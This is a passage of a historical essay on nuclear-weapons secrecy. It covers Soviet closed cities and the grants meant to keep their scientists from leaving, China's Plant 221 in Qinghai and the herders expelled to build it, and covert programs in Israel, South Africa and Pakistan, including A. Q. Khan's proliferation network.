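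GAO warned in 1999 that restrictions on access to the cities were holding back the Nuclear Cities Initiative. Companies had little reason to invest in factories their managers might not be allowed to visit, and Russian authorities denied some access requests from the Americans running the program. The two governments did not renew their agreement when it expired, and the initiative ended in September 2006.

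### Two studies of what grants did

The strongest evidence on the effect of grants comes from a private program. In December 1992 the financier George Soros announced $100 million for scientists in the former Soviet Union. His International Science Foundation wanted to spend the money quickly, so it used a simple rule for its first grants. Applicants would get $500, roughly a year's salary at the time, if they had published at least three papers in listed journals since 1988 and met a few conditions about income and time abroad.

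The rule made the grant's effects measurable because a scientist with two papers, who could not get the grant, was probably much like one with three, who could. In *Saving Soviet Science*, Ganguli (2011) compared scientists on either side of the cutoff and found that the grant more than doubled the number of papers they went on to publish. It also kept people from leaving science, particularly outside Moscow, where other funding was scarcer. Ganguli's published version (2017) reports that these effects were long-lasting and puts the number of recipients at more than 28,000.

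The $500 grant seems to have reduced emigration, but only in Moscow. A second grant, which gave the best scientists $1,000 to share with their research teams, seems to have made emigration easier, probably because scientists who kept publishing remained attractive to foreign universities.

Unlike the designers at Sarov, the scientists Ganguli studied were basic researchers who published in open journals, and most probably worked at the Academy of Sciences. Weapons designers couldn't publish their main work, so many would have struggled to show three papers. Most of the emigrants in the study also wanted ordinary scientific careers. The results are good evidence that small sums can keep scientists at work when their salaries collapse, but Ganguli did not measure whether anyone sold weapons secrets.

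Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, asked about that danger more directly. In 2002 and 2003 they surveyed 602 physicists, chemists and biologists at 20 Russian institutes. About a fifth said that they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Among scientists who had received Western grants the figure was 12 percent, compared with 25 percent among those who had not. (The two groups were about the same size, so these figures average to between 18 and 19 percent. The lecture summary gives 21 percent overall, which must come from a slightly different count.)

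The nuclear ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so nobody at the weapons laboratories in Sarov or Snezhinsk took part in the survey. The article's abstract calls the respondents weapons scientists, but they worked in fields that could be relevant to weapons, and only some had worked on weapons themselves. Those who had were no more or less likely than the others to consider a move. This is mildly reassuring about the designers the survey missed, although they had much more valuable knowledge to sell.

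The grants may not have caused the whole difference between 12 and 25 percent. Scientists who win Western grants tend to have foreign contacts and good prospects elsewhere, and might have been less interested in North Korea anyway. Ball and Gerber's conference paper, also titled *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, reports that Russian grants had no such effect, which suggests that the Western result did not come simply from better scientists winning more grants. But Western and Russian programs may have picked different people. The ISTC program paid for the survey to evaluate its own work, and Ball's laboratory took part in the American aid programs. Scientists who said they would consider a job in Iran would also not necessarily have taken one, let alone built a weapon there.

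### Why so few are known to have gone

Schweitzer wrote in 2000 that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets. This was much better than many people had feared, and the aid programs, which often get credit for it, probably deserve some. But according to the 1997 magazine report, the ISTC had reached about 15,000 of the 60,000 weapons scientists, so something else must have restrained most of the other 45,000. The ISTC also opened only in 1994, after three years of falling pay. The U.S. Office of Technology Assessment had warned in 1994 that Western governments might have only marginal influence over events in Russia.

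Patriotism plausibly explains part of why scientists stayed. Ball said the scientists in her survey felt a strong moral responsibility for how others used their research and put Russia's interests above their own. People tend to describe themselves this way to interviewers, but many of these scientists had also stayed at their institutes through years of bad pay, which is stronger evidence than what they said.

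Exit controls probably mattered most for people in the closed cities. Residents who knew state secrets still faced limits on their movements after 1991, so a bomb designer could not freely travel to a country such as Iran. Most scientists in Ball and Gerber's survey approved of controls on weapons researchers working abroad. Controls explain much less about biologists. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, about 300 former employees of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organization, had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere.

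There may also have been fewer buyers than people imagined, since a hostile government would have been wary of a stranger who turned up offering secrets. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a biological weapons institute, wrote in his memoir that he was desperate for work in March 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. The next year he made a similar offer to the president of Kalmykia, a Russian republic. He reportedly heard nothing back. This is only one man's account, and there was some market for nuclear skills, since the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan bought and sold them.

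The last possibility is that more knowledge got out than anyone noticed. Nobody knows how many Biopreparat scientists went to countries with biological weapons programs. Knowledge could also leave Russia without any scientist emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) thought the problem had shifted toward Russian institutions training foreign specialists in Russia. They cited a St. Petersburg university that taught Iranian students until the Russian government closed the course in July 1998 on national security grounds. The 1999 GAO report said that some scientists paid by the American programs had also continued to help other countries' weapons programs. Arnaudo, in *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program*, notes that some of the institutes in IPP supplied technology and expertise for Iran's nuclear power plant at Bushehr. That was a Russian state contract, so a count of emigrants or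 defectors would have missed it.

Exit controls and a sense of duty seem to explain better than Western grants why bomb designers stayed in the closed cities, because both were in place before the money arrived. Grants probably did more to keep scientists who were free to leave. These conclusions are tentative because the programs never ran a proper comparison at the nuclear laboratories, and the Russian government would not have allowed one.

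### Why the fence stayed

Journalists in the early 1990s called the nuclear cities "Beria reserves", after Stalin's security chief, and urged the government to open them. Some nuclear scientists objected that this would endanger nuclear security. Many other residents did not want the cities opened either, as the two votes in Ozersk showed.

The 1999 vote is more surprising than the 1989 vote because residents had by then lived through years of late wages and shortages. The main benefit they had left was the safety the fence provided, at a time when people all over Russia worried about crime and disorder. Those who objected to living behind the fence were also the most likely to have moved away, so the remaining voters probably liked it more than earlier residents had.

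A 1992 law turned the secret cities into ZATOs and provides the legal basis for the fence. It put them under federal ministries, mainly those for atomic energy and defense, and made them fairly independent of the surrounding regional governments. The cities also got their names back and appeared on public maps, and in 1995 Arzamas-16 officially became Sarov. The government partially opened some of them, but outsiders still needed a pass. Aftergood relays a 2011 Russian magazine account that people got passes most easily if they had close relatives in a city, had found a job there, or had married a resident. Anyone caught sneaking in risked a fine and immediate expulsion.

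Siddiqi counts 45 ZATOs in 2009 and 38 in 2019, and attributes the change to how officials define a ZATO. The ten nuclear cities are still ZATOs. Controls on leaving are far looser than under Stalin and depend mainly on how much classified information a person has. Controls on entering remain strict, particularly for foreigners.

Sarov now has just under 100,000 inhabitants, and its laboratory still designs nuclear weapons under the state nuclear corporation Rosatom. The laboratory no longer has trouble paying its staff, but it struggles to compete with Moscow for recruits. In 2025 Rosatom recognized that young Muscovites do not find the town attractive. It recruits instead at regional universities, such as those in Nizhny Novgorod.

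## China's nuclear weapons base in Qinghai

China started building its own closed nuclear base in August 1958, while the Soviet Union was still helping it develop a bomb. Soviet advisers, whose government had been running closed cities for twelve years, approved the site. The base, formally named Plant 221, was on Jinyintan, a grassland in Haiyan county in the northwestern province of Qinghai.

CERNET's *Debris, Weeds Shadow China's Nuclear Weapon Site* (2001) puts the plant 101 kilometers from Xining, the provincial capital, and 3,200 meters above sea level, about 1,000 meters higher than Los Alamos. The closed zone covered 1,170 square kilometers, five times the fenced area at Sarov, and contained 18 sub-plants, an underground command center and housing. According to The Independent's *Plant 221*, a reprinted New York Times report from 2018, up to 30,000 scientists, workers and guards lived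 there at its peak.

Outsiders knew the base as the Qinghai Mine or the Qinghai General Machinery Factory. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reports that it was also called the Ninth Academy and that Marshal Nie Rongzhen directed the work. The name Jinyintan disappeared from maps and newspapers, and the authorities banned a film called *Jinyintan* after it had been showing for a few months.

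Chinese official accounts cover the construction and the tests proudly and in detail, but most of what is known about the people who suffered comes from a few former insiders. One is Yin Shusheng, who investigated the clearing of the grassland as a Qinghai police officer in 1963. *The Agony of Jinyintan* (Yin, 2021), a translation of a memoir he published in a Chinese magazine in 2012, draws on his diary and the papers he kept.

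### Clearing the grassland

Most of the people living on Jinyintan were Tibetan and Mongolian herders. Science and Technology Daily (2024), a Chinese state newspaper, reports only that they moved away almost overnight. According to the site's museum, they left voluntarily, with the government's help, and received thousands of sheep as a reward.

The government and Yin at least agree on the number of families. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Factory’ emerges from cloud of secrecy* gives the official figure of 1,715. Yin puts the total at 9,325 people, about half the county's population.

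Yin describes a forced march that began on October 20, 1958. Officials gave families two or three days to get ready, or sometimes a single night, and let each family take three animals to carry its belongings. Armed police and militiamen escorted and abused them. The 2,183 people going to Qilian county walked for 26 days and met a blizzard in the mountains. Of the 2,649 going to Gangcha county, more than 400 died on the journey. The survivors' livestock became collective property, and the herders had to work for the ranches that took it.

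Yin's figures for Qilian are inconsistent. He writes that the county listed 879 arrivals and that 304 people had therefore died, but 879 arrivals would leave 1,304 people missing. The arrivals figure is probably missing a digit, since 1,879 arrivals would give exactly 304 deaths. Even using the lower figure of 304 deaths, more than 700 people died on the two journeys.

The herders were already frightened when the order to leave came. From June to October 1958, the police arrested 734 people in the county for supposedly plotting a rebellion. Of these, 631 belonged to wolf-hunting teams that the county government had set up to protect the herds. Only 63 of the accused had a court hearing. Interrogators tortured some who would not confess, and 17 people died.

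This violence had other causes besides the base. Officials all over Qinghai were forcing herders to hand their animals to collectives as part of Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward, and a revolt that started in April 1958 had spread to 24 counties. Yin thinks protecting the bomb gave officials one more excuse for repression. Many of the arrests might have happened without the base, but the state expelled the 9,325 people specifically to make room for the plant. Yin accepted that some resettlement was necessary but objected to how officials did it.

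Yin's investigation lasted just 15 days, and local officials refused to let him visit the resettled families. He relied on police files, resettlement lists and letters of appeal, so his death counts are rough. But survivors have told similar stories. In interviews that a Mongolian researcher published in 2007, one survivor said "we weren't counted as humans".

### Assigned to the plateau

The Chinese state could assign people to nuclear work, whereas Oppenheimer had to persuade physicists to come to Los Alamos. The assignments began in the universities. As Lu (2008) recounts, the Communist Party's leaders decided in January 1955 to build a nuclear industry, and soon planned special physics departments in Beijing and Lanzhou to train people for it. Zheng Chunkai, a student leader in physics at Peking University, was "secretly" assigned to nuclear physics in 1958 and stayed on at the university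 as a teacher until 1999.

People in lower-ranking jobs knew even less about where they were going. Dong Zhiyong, a 22-year-old in a transport unit, arrived in Qinghai in 1958 expecting to grow potatoes, according to *Factory 221* (Liu, 2015).

The staff included Wang Ganchang, Deng Jiaxian and others of China's leading physicists, as well as Guo Yonghuai, who had spent 16 years studying and working abroad. None of them could tell anyone where they were or what they were doing, so the prominent scientists had to drop out of public life.

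Official and critical accounts both describe families who knew little about their relatives' work. *Once Secret, China's Atomic City Opens Its Doors to History* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a celebratory article, describes many such families. Yin writes that they did not even know where their relatives worked.

Some families eventually joined the workers. Lin Xuerong came to the base in 1958. His son Lin Jiuxing was born in 1964 in Shandong, on the other side of the country, and later moved to Qinghai with his mother and two sisters. He went to the base's technical school and then, like his father, worked in its transport department. By then Plant 221 had become a town with a second generation, much like the Soviet closed cities.

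Security inside the base was more like Oak Ridge's than Los Alamos's. Staff could not discuss their work with people in other units. Some units had to take different routes to their worksites, and soldiers guarded every building. A few experts and leaders had passes to walk around freely. According to Yin, most employees had no idea what they were helping to make.

All mail went through a special system, and Yin thinks that some of the staff never knew that security officers were reading their letters, whereas residents of Los Alamos knew about the censor. People at Plant 221 who revealed secrets, usually by accident, could be criticized, transferred or sent to a labor camp.

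American intelligence learned of the first atomic test in advance from satellites, which would have shown preparations at the test site in Xinjiang, the region to the west. Yin counts this as a failure of this system, but it required no leak from Plant 221. The Soviet government did not need a leak to find the base either, because its own experts had approved the location.

### Building through the famine

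Construction had barely started when one of the worst famines in history struck China, lasting from roughly 1959 to 1961. The Carnegie Council cites an official figure of 15 million deaths and scholars' estimates of 20 to 43 million. Qinghai's population fell from about 2.6 million to about 2.05 million by 1962, and starvation seems to have caused most of the loss.

The government kept sending people to the base during the famine. Seetao's *We built the 221 factory in the grassland* (2021) is an oral history by construction workers who got their orders in March 1960. Newcomers lived in tents, drank alkaline water and boiled wild plants to eat. Huanqiu describes Nankai University students rehearsing a play about Guo Yonghuai who found these scenes the hardest to act because none of them had experienced such hardship.

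Clearing the herders off the grassland had probably made the food shortage worse, because they produced the meat and milk there and 20,000 of their animals died on the way to Qilian. At least one herding family later supplied meat and milk to the scientists. As the base was a national priority, its staff may have eaten better than people in the surrounding villages. But they accepted controls similar to those in the Soviet closed cities and got much less in return, and in those years the base had nothing like those cities' well-stocked shops.

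The work was crude and dangerous. The second sub-plant, which took up the most land, made high explosives and did the final assembly. Science and Technology Daily describes workers there cutting explosives by hand with copper saws, under cold water to prevent heating. They melted explosives in double-walled aluminum pots, with steam between the walls, and made molds out of kraft paper and strawboard. The important workshops were partly or wholly buried to hide them and contain any blast.

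Some veterans also say that the plant did not protect them properly from radiation, or give them effective treatment when they later developed cancer.

### Two bombs in 32 months

Workers had largely finished the base by June 1964. China tested its first atomic bomb on October 16, 1964, and its first hydrogen bomb in June 1967, two years and eight months later. The same step took the United States more than seven years.

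*Qian Sanqiang*, a biographical account of the physicist, attributes the speed of China's hydrogen bomb development to an early start. At the beginning of the 1960s, Qian set up a theoretical group and an experimental group at the Institute of Atomic Energy to do preliminary research for the bomb. Chinese scientists had therefore been working on the problem for several years before the atomic test, so the 32 months between the atomic and hydrogen bomb tests understate how long the work took.

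Zhang (1989), a memoir about the Chinese Academy of Sciences, emphasizes the academy's cooperation with the military, industry and universities. The academy's institutes worked with them on theory, uranium separation, detonation, test instruments and radiation protection. Both accounts credit the institutions they describe, and neither is neutral, but they agree that much of the essential work took place outside Plant 221.

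The weapons designers had also started out in Beijing. If the base was not largely complete until four months before the first test, living there can't have had much effect on how quickly they designed the bomb. The plateau was most obviously useful for the explosives work, which needed a lot of empty land.

Soviet experts helped choose the site and advised the program in its first years, although in the official Chinese account, China developed its nuclear weapons alone. A caption in an exhibition at the site, quoted by Phayul, mocks the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev for saying that China could not develop a bomb in 20 years. Khrushchev withdrew his offer of help in June 1959, and the last Soviet experts left within months, taking blueprints and shredding drawings. The claim of self-reliance is much fairer for the hydrogen bomb than for the program as a whole.

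China also knew from other countries' tests that a hydrogen bomb would work, an advantage the Americans had lacked. Many of the staff were devoted to the cause. Liao Tianli, a writer who has interviewed scientists from the project, summed up their attitude as "I'll do whatever Chairman Mao tells me to." An early start, the knowledge that success was possible and priority for a poor country's resources seem enough to explain the project's speed without much contribution from isolation.

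### The purge

In 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, a campaign to rid the country and the Party of supposed enemies. Plant 221 was an easy target because the hated Soviets had helped build it. Rival factions fought there, and in 1969 the base began a formal campaign to find class enemies among its staff.

Yin takes his figures from a 2010 magazine article by Wang Jingheng. Over two years, investigators persecuted more than 4,000 employees, including 90 percent of the senior and mid-level scientists and technicians. More than 310 people were injured or left disabled, more than 40 killed themselves, and the authorities executed five.

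Wei Shijie, a physicist who worked with explosives at the plant in the 1960s, gives similar totals. He estimates that officials detained and interrogated about 4,000 people and that about 50 were executed, beaten to death or driven to suicide. Wei may have taken these totals from the same article, so they may not independently confirm it. He also says he saw interrogators club Qian Jin, one of the plant's top scientists, who died a few days later.

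The Cultural Revolution brought similar violence to open cities and universities throughout China, so isolation did not cause the purge, but it probably made the victims more helpless. They could not easily leave, their letters went through the security office, and many of their relatives did not know where they were. By contrast, the expelled herders, who lived outside the fence, had sent enough complaints to Beijing to bring several teams of investigators to the county, although that did them little good. Secrecy also made accusations of spying harder to disprove, because the accused handled secrets and had often worked with Soviet advisers.

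The worst of the purge came after the atomic and hydrogen bombs had both worked, so those successes are not evidence that the plant's scientists could perform well under such treatment. Persecuting nine-tenths of the senior staff must have disrupted the work, though nobody has measured by how much.

### The move to Sichuan and the memorial

The government eventually moved nuclear weapons design and production to Mianyang, in Sichuan province (Arms Control Wonk, 2005). Mianyang was part of the "third line", a program to build defense plants deep in the interior, where they would be hard for an enemy to reach. Qinghai was also remote, but by the late 1960s the most likely enemy was the Soviet Union, which reportedly considered a strike on China's nuclear sites and knew exactly where Plant 221 was.

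In 1987 the government decided to close the base. Phayul's *China nuclear site made museum* (2003) reports that Xinhua, the state news agency, described the closure as in line with China's demand for a worldwide ban on nuclear weapons. This is hard to take at face value, since weapons work continued in Sichuan. A simpler explanation is that the country no longer needed the old plant.

After years of cleanup, the authorities handed the site over to the local government in 1995, and the residential area became the town of Xihai. In 2001, sheep were grazing among the crumbling factory walls. The government named the base a national site for patriotic education in 2005 and opened a memorial hall in 2009. In *Former nuclear base keeps pioneering spirit alive*, Zhou (2025) interviewed a visitor who had once built secret plants in the mountains of Guizhou and was overcome with nostalgia because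 the buildings looked exactly the same.

The memorial hall, which Lin Jiuxing helped design, received about 346,000 visits in 2025. Lin's father is buried nearby, with his mother's ashes beside the grave, and Lin hopes to be laid to rest there too. His attachment is good evidence that some families came to love the place, but it may not be typical, because people with bitter memories are less likely to help design a museum.

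A corridor outside displays the names of more than 30,000 people who worked at the base. When the New York Times visited, the museum did not mention the purge and did not admit foreigners. Wei said some former plant officials had urged him not to dwell on the purge.

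## Secret weapons work without closed cities: Israel, South Africa and Pakistan

Israel, South Africa and Pakistan developed nuclear weapons without building closed cities, whereas China built a closed town for its weapons scientists. The three states guarded workplaces rather than towns, and relied heavily on false accounts of what the workplaces were for. South Africa made most of its six atomic bombs in a two-story building off a road where the only sign read "Workshop".

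### Israel's two secrets

Israel built its nuclear complex near Dimona, in the Negev desert, under a confidential 1957 agreement with France. *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025) describes the project as a secret within a secret, because very few people in either country knew that it included a six-story underground plant for extracting weapons-grade plutonium from the reactor's used fuel.

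The Israeli staff lived in ordinary towns such as Dimona and Beersheba and commuted to the site. According to the journalist Seymour Hersh, the French workers who helped build it could not write directly to friends and relatives and had to send their letters through a post office box in Latin America. The Soviet Union's German specialists had similarly used a post office box in Moscow.

A construction site of this size was hard to hide from foreigners living in Israel. The U.S. government first learned of Dimona in the summer of 1960, when an American company official talked to diplomats in Tel Aviv, according to History News Network's *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project*. Israeli officials had told the Americans the site was a textile plant. In documents edited by Cohen and Burr (2015), senior American officials complained of a "clearly apparent lack of candor". An aide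 to Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told the embassy that keeping the project secret had been a "stupid mistake".

On December 21, 1960, Ben-Gurion disclosed to parliament that Israel was building a research reactor. He kept its purpose secret, saying it would serve industry, agriculture, health and science.

American scientists made eight visits to Dimona between 1961 and 1969, seven of them after President Kennedy forced Israel to accept regular inspections. The staff spent weeks preparing for each visit, hiding the underground plant and camouflaging other parts of the site. The director, Manes Pratt, told the visitors that Israel was gaining experience for a future nuclear power industry.

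The inspectors had little time to check this story. In January 1965 Israel gave them one day instead of the two they had requested, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. Kintner, who went on two of the trips, recalled spending a full day at Dimona each time. In his interview, held in the University of Maryland's digital archive, he said the Americans had their own cover story and toured universities and other laboratories as if they had come to advise Israel on its whole scientific program.

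The deception fooled the inspectors. The 1965 team saw no near-term possibility of a weapons program, although Israel finished the underground plant that year. In April 1967 another team reported that no such plant existed or was under construction. About a month later, as war approached, Israel secretly assembled two or three nuclear devices.

The inner secret had leaked by then. In December 1960 a committee of American intelligence analysts wrote that the project included a plutonium separation plant, but later estimates left this out, and nobody has explained why. In March 1967 the head of State Department intelligence passed on a report from sources in Tel Aviv that Israel had a separation plant at Dimona, or had almost finished one. He doubted their claim that Israel could make a weapon within six to eight weeks, and wanted the next inspectors to look into the allegations, but that group,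 the April team, found nothing.

Some people in Washington remained suspicious, as Cohen and Burr (2021) note in *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans’ Noses*. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, told American diplomats after a visit in January 1965 that he was convinced Israel had already started building weapons. But a team of experts who had been inside Dimona probably seemed more reliable than an anonymous source or a visiting professor. The inspections may have protected the secret better than keeping the Americans out would have.

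Israel also had American help after 1969, when President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir made a private deal and the United States stopped pressing Israel about its weapons. Israel still neither confirms nor denies having them.

### Mordechai Vanunu

The public got its first detailed account of the weapons work from Mordechai Vanunu, a technician in the underground plant who came to oppose nuclear weapons. He smuggled in a camera and took photographs before leaving his job in 1985. The Sunday Times of London published his story in October 1986, 29 years after the agreement with France. By then, Israeli agents had lured him from London to Rome, drugged him and taken him back to Israel. A court tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years in prison, more than 11 of which he spent in solitary confinement.

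The newspaper put Dimona's staff at about 2,700, of whom only a small fraction could enter the underground plant. Vanunu was one of the few with access, although security officers knew about his left-wing politics and had a warning on file. Oppenheimer was also given access to secret work despite such a warning.

A closed city would have had a better chance of stopping Vanunu than of stopping most of the spies at Los Alamos, who handed over information on approved trips while they were still trusted employees. Vanunu quit, went abroad and talked to a newspaper. To prevent this, Israel would have needed to restrict his movements for years after he left, because he would still have remembered what he saw. His disclosure also came too late to affect whether Israel got the bomb, because it had assembled its first devices 19 years earlier.

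### South Africa's workshop

South African scientists began enriching uranium in the 1960s in a small warehouse in central Pretoria, then moved to the Pelindaba research center outside the city. By 1970 so many people and organizations knew about the project that the government decided it could no longer keep the work secret. It announced that it would build an enrichment plant, which it described as commercial. This account comes from a 1994 history by the Institute for Science and International Security that relies largely on officials who had worked on the program or overseen it, and who had an interest in making it look well run.

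Only three engineers did the early research on the bomb's design, according to J.W. de Villiers, who later chaired the state's nuclear agency. In 1972 and 1973 a small team from the agency worked at a propulsion laboratory in the Cape Province. An official of Armscor, the state arms company, doubted that the laboratory's managers knew what the team was doing.

Sources disagree about when South Africa's nuclear work became a weapons program, so it is hard to say how long the secret lasted. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a chronology by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, cites an American intelligence report that dates the start to 1973. President F.W. de Klerk said the decision was made in 1974, and other South African officials said the purpose was peaceful until 1977 or later.

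Outsiders found out about the program because the team needed somewhere to test a device. In the summer of 1977 Soviet intelligence noticed preparations at a site in the Kalahari Desert and alerted the United States. An American official told the Washington Post that he was "99 percent certain" the preparations were for an atomic test. Western governments pressed South Africa not to go ahead, and de Villiers ordered the site closed. Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer who spied for the Soviet Union, later said a Russian had told him that the Soviets had already raised the program with the Americans in 1976.

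The government continued the work at a site that was much harder to notice. In 1980 Armscor built a facility called Circle, about 15 kilometers from Pelindaba, deep inside its vehicle-testing compound. An embankment blocked the view from a nearby road. Managers rejected proposals to put sophisticated communications equipment on the roof because foreign intelligence might have noticed it. Only people who worked on the project could enter the building.

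Circle employed about 100 people in the early 1980s. About 40 worked directly on the weapons, and only 20 of them built the devices. The rest of the staff handled administration and security. By 1989 the total had grown to 300, with about half working directly on weapons. The Army had first expected to put roughly 300 people at Los Alamos too.

Everyone at Circle needed a top secret clearance, and only native-born South Africans with no other citizenship could get one. The rule excluded immigrants and dual nationals, who might have had divided loyalties or found it easy to move abroad. It could not exclude people who later turned against the work itself, as Vanunu did. It also left fewer qualified candidates in a country that had few nuclear specialists.

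Work at Circle was unpleasant in some of the ways that life in an enclave can be. The building had no windows, and employees found it cramped and claustrophobic. They were relieved to see the better-lit offices that Armscor built nearby in the late 1980s. One employee recalled considerable stress during those years, when the team had to finish most of the bombs. At the state nuclear agency, scientists grew discouraged with their reduced role after Armscor took over most of the weapons work, and they began to leave. According to an Armscor official, research on more advanced weapons helped keep people at Circle interested in maintaining the existing ones.

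Secrecy also slowed the work. Circle had to make many items itself that an open project could have bought. This and very strict safety and reliability standards delayed Armscor's first bomb that met its own specifications until August 1987, more than six years after the building opened. The program ended with six completed weapons and a seventh under construction, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *South Africa Nuclear Overview*.

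### Dismantling and disclosure

De Klerk became president in September 1989, and in early 1990 he ordered an end to the program. The Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and the bombs were hindering better relations with other countries. Workers began taking the weapons apart in July 1990 and finished removing the uranium in September 1991.

The government dismantled the bombs as secretly as it had built them. Workers moved the uranium back to Pelindaba at night. At first Armscor had soldiers patrol the road, but it stopped the patrols because local people noticed them and one demanded to know what was going on. Later shipments attracted less attention. Workers removed walls and broke up the concrete floor at Circle so that officials could plausibly deny that anyone had ever worked with uranium there. Several people on the project thought the secret would never come out.

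They were wrong, partly because South Africa had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and had to declare its nuclear material. International inspectors who arrived that November suspected a weapons program when they saw how much weapon-grade uranium the country had. Although the inspectors were bound to confidentiality, details reached the press. The African National Congress, the main opposition movement, accused the government of hiding material. On March 24, 1993, de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and destroyed them. Most of the classified documents had already been shredded.

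No member of Circle's staff is known to have revealed its purpose while it was making bombs. That is a better record than Los Alamos's or Dimona's, but Circle had far fewer people and ran for only about eight years. A foreign intelligence service that had recruited someone there would also have had good reason to keep quiet. Western intelligence knew about at least one older weapons building at Pelindaba and told the inspectors where to look.

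### Kahuta and its director

Pakistan's enrichment program began with a leak. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of the European enrichment consortium Urenco and had access to classified documents. Dutch authorities began to notice him in 1975, and his employer moved him to less sensitive work. That December he left for Pakistan, according to the Arms Control Association's *Closing Pandora's Box*.

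The Pakistani government made A.Q. Khan head of a new enrichment laboratory, which settled at Kahuta, near Islamabad. The country already had an Atomic Energy Commission, but Khan got results faster and demanded to work independently. *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan* (2009) describes how little supervision he had. Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who at first directed the weapons program personally, set up a small office to solve problems for Khan and the Commission's chairman, Munir Ahmad Khan, but the office did not regulate either man.

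Bhutto's successor, General Zia ul-Haq, gave Khan still more freedom. Zia worried that foreign intelligence was penetrating the program, so he ordered more secrecy and compartmentalization. Other officials then knew less about what Khan was doing. In 1981 Zia renamed the laboratory after Khan.

Rivalry with the Commission made A. Q. Khan even more secretive. He hid his activities from its officials as well as from foreigners, and his laboratory took on bomb design, which was beyond its mandate. Zia encouraged Munir Khan to report on A. Q. Khan, but apparently also gave A. Q. Khan private permission to duplicate the Commission's work. Each organization tried to discredit the other in public, and A. Q. Khan's laboratory, which held some of the country's most important secrets, employed at least 20 journalists for this. From 1987 its scientists also published papers that advertised their technical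 progress. The papers attracted foreign intelligence officers, some of whom approached A. Q. Khan and his associates about possible deals.

The rivalry may have sped up the weapons program, as competition between laboratories could do in the Soviet Union. But Pakistan's leaders judged the laboratories mainly by their results and had no institution that could check how the laboratories achieved them.

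Khan had privileges that no employee at Los Alamos or Sarov would have been given. For more than two decades nobody checked his foreign travel, and his itinerary was a national secret. Only the president could question what he imported or exported. An aide to President Pervez Musharraf, quoted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, said Khan had "a complete blank check" and could go anywhere.

The laboratory's security force reported to Khan, and its job was to protect him and his organization from foreign spies, not to watch him. According to *Pakistan’s nuclear oversight reforms* (2009), Khan paid the officials in charge. A guard who suspected him would have had to accuse his employer, a national hero, of misusing information that the guard had no authority to see.

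### The largest known leak

Khan's network began as a way to buy equipment for Pakistan. By 1987 his associates were selling nuclear technology to Iran, and the network later supplied Libya and, according to American officials, North Korea. The Arms Control Association cites reports that he made more than $100 million from Libya alone. *The A. Q. Khan network causes and implications* (Clary, 2005) calls the affair "the most severe loss of control over nuclear technology ever".

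Pakistani officials investigated Khan in 2000 and searched a plane he had chartered to North Korea, but found nothing. Musharraf forced him to retire from the laboratory in 2001 and made him a special adviser with the rank of a cabinet minister, a post that Physics Today reported in *Pakistan Reshuffles Weapons Program* (2001). The network collapsed only after Khan's customers exposed it. In October 2003 Iran admitted to international inspectors that it had foreign suppliers. Libya gave up its weapons programs that December and revealed much more. Khan confessed on television on February 4, 2004, and Musharraf pardoned him the next day.

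In his confession, Khan said that no government official had authorized the sales, but there are good reasons to doubt this. He reportedly told investigators that several army chiefs had known about them, and former Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto said that no Pakistani believed he had acted alone. Fox News' *The A.Q. Khan report by Pakistan ISI* reproduces what it presents as a Pakistani intelligence service report. According to that report, a prime minister's adviser directed the first help to Iran, but the document plays down the damage in ways that favor Khan. Clary concludes that Khan was largely a rogue actor, and *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan* found no evidence that anyone clearly ordered him to supply Iran, though several leaders may have been sympathetic.

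Guards at a laboratory gate could not have stopped Khan's sales. The main failure was that nobody supervised him, if he mostly acted alone, but if generals approved the sales, secrecy kept the decision from civilian leaders and the public.

Pakistan created a military body, the Strategic Plans Division, to oversee the laboratories. Scientists now needed clearance to travel abroad or publish, and the laboratories had to report their spending. Khan clashed with the Division over his travel and media appearances. Four agencies reportedly screen key staff and their families every two years, though much of the information about these controls comes from the Division itself.

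The government also had to deal with nuclear scientists who had already retired. In August 2001 two of them, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Abdul Majid, met al-Qaeda leaders in Afghanistan. They were not weapons designers and could not have given al-Qaeda a bomb by themselves. Pakistan afterwards began giving retired scientists new posts inside the country, which made foreign employers less attractive and kept the scientists where officials could watch them.

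### What took the place of an enclave

| | People involved | When outsiders knew | Who gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | About 2,700 at Dimona, few with access to the underground plant | The site: 3 years (1957 to 1960). A detailed public account: 29 years | An American company official; later Vanunu |
| South Africa | About 100 at Circle, rising to 300 | The weapons program: about 4 years (1973 to 1977). Circle's role: about 12 years (1981 to 1993) | Soviet intelligence; later the government itself |
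| Pakistan | Some 40 publicly identified associates of Khan | Enrichment: about 3 years (1976 to 1979). Khan's exports: about 16 years (1987 to 2003) | Purchases abroad; later Iran and Libya |

The figure of 40 associates, from *Nuclear Black Markets* (Fitzpatrick, 2007), includes foreign businessmen and is not comparable with staff numbers at Dimona or Circle. Kahuta was an industrial plant and employed far more than 40 people.

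In each country, the existence of a nuclear project leaked within about four years, while more specific secrets lasted at least a decade. A small staff helped most where a state could separate the secret work from everything around it. Circle's 20 bomb builders depended on a publicly known enrichment plant, but the plant's workers did not need to know what happened in the vehicle-testing compound. The bomb builders were also few enough to live in and around a large city without anyone wondering why they had come. The planners of Oak Ridge had to house tens of thousands of people, so they could hardly have avoided building a new town.

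Keeping the number of people involved small does not protect a state from a leak by someone at the top. A technician can reveal only what is in his own workshop, but compartmentalization did not restrict Khan, who had the designs, the suppliers, the aircraft and the security officers.

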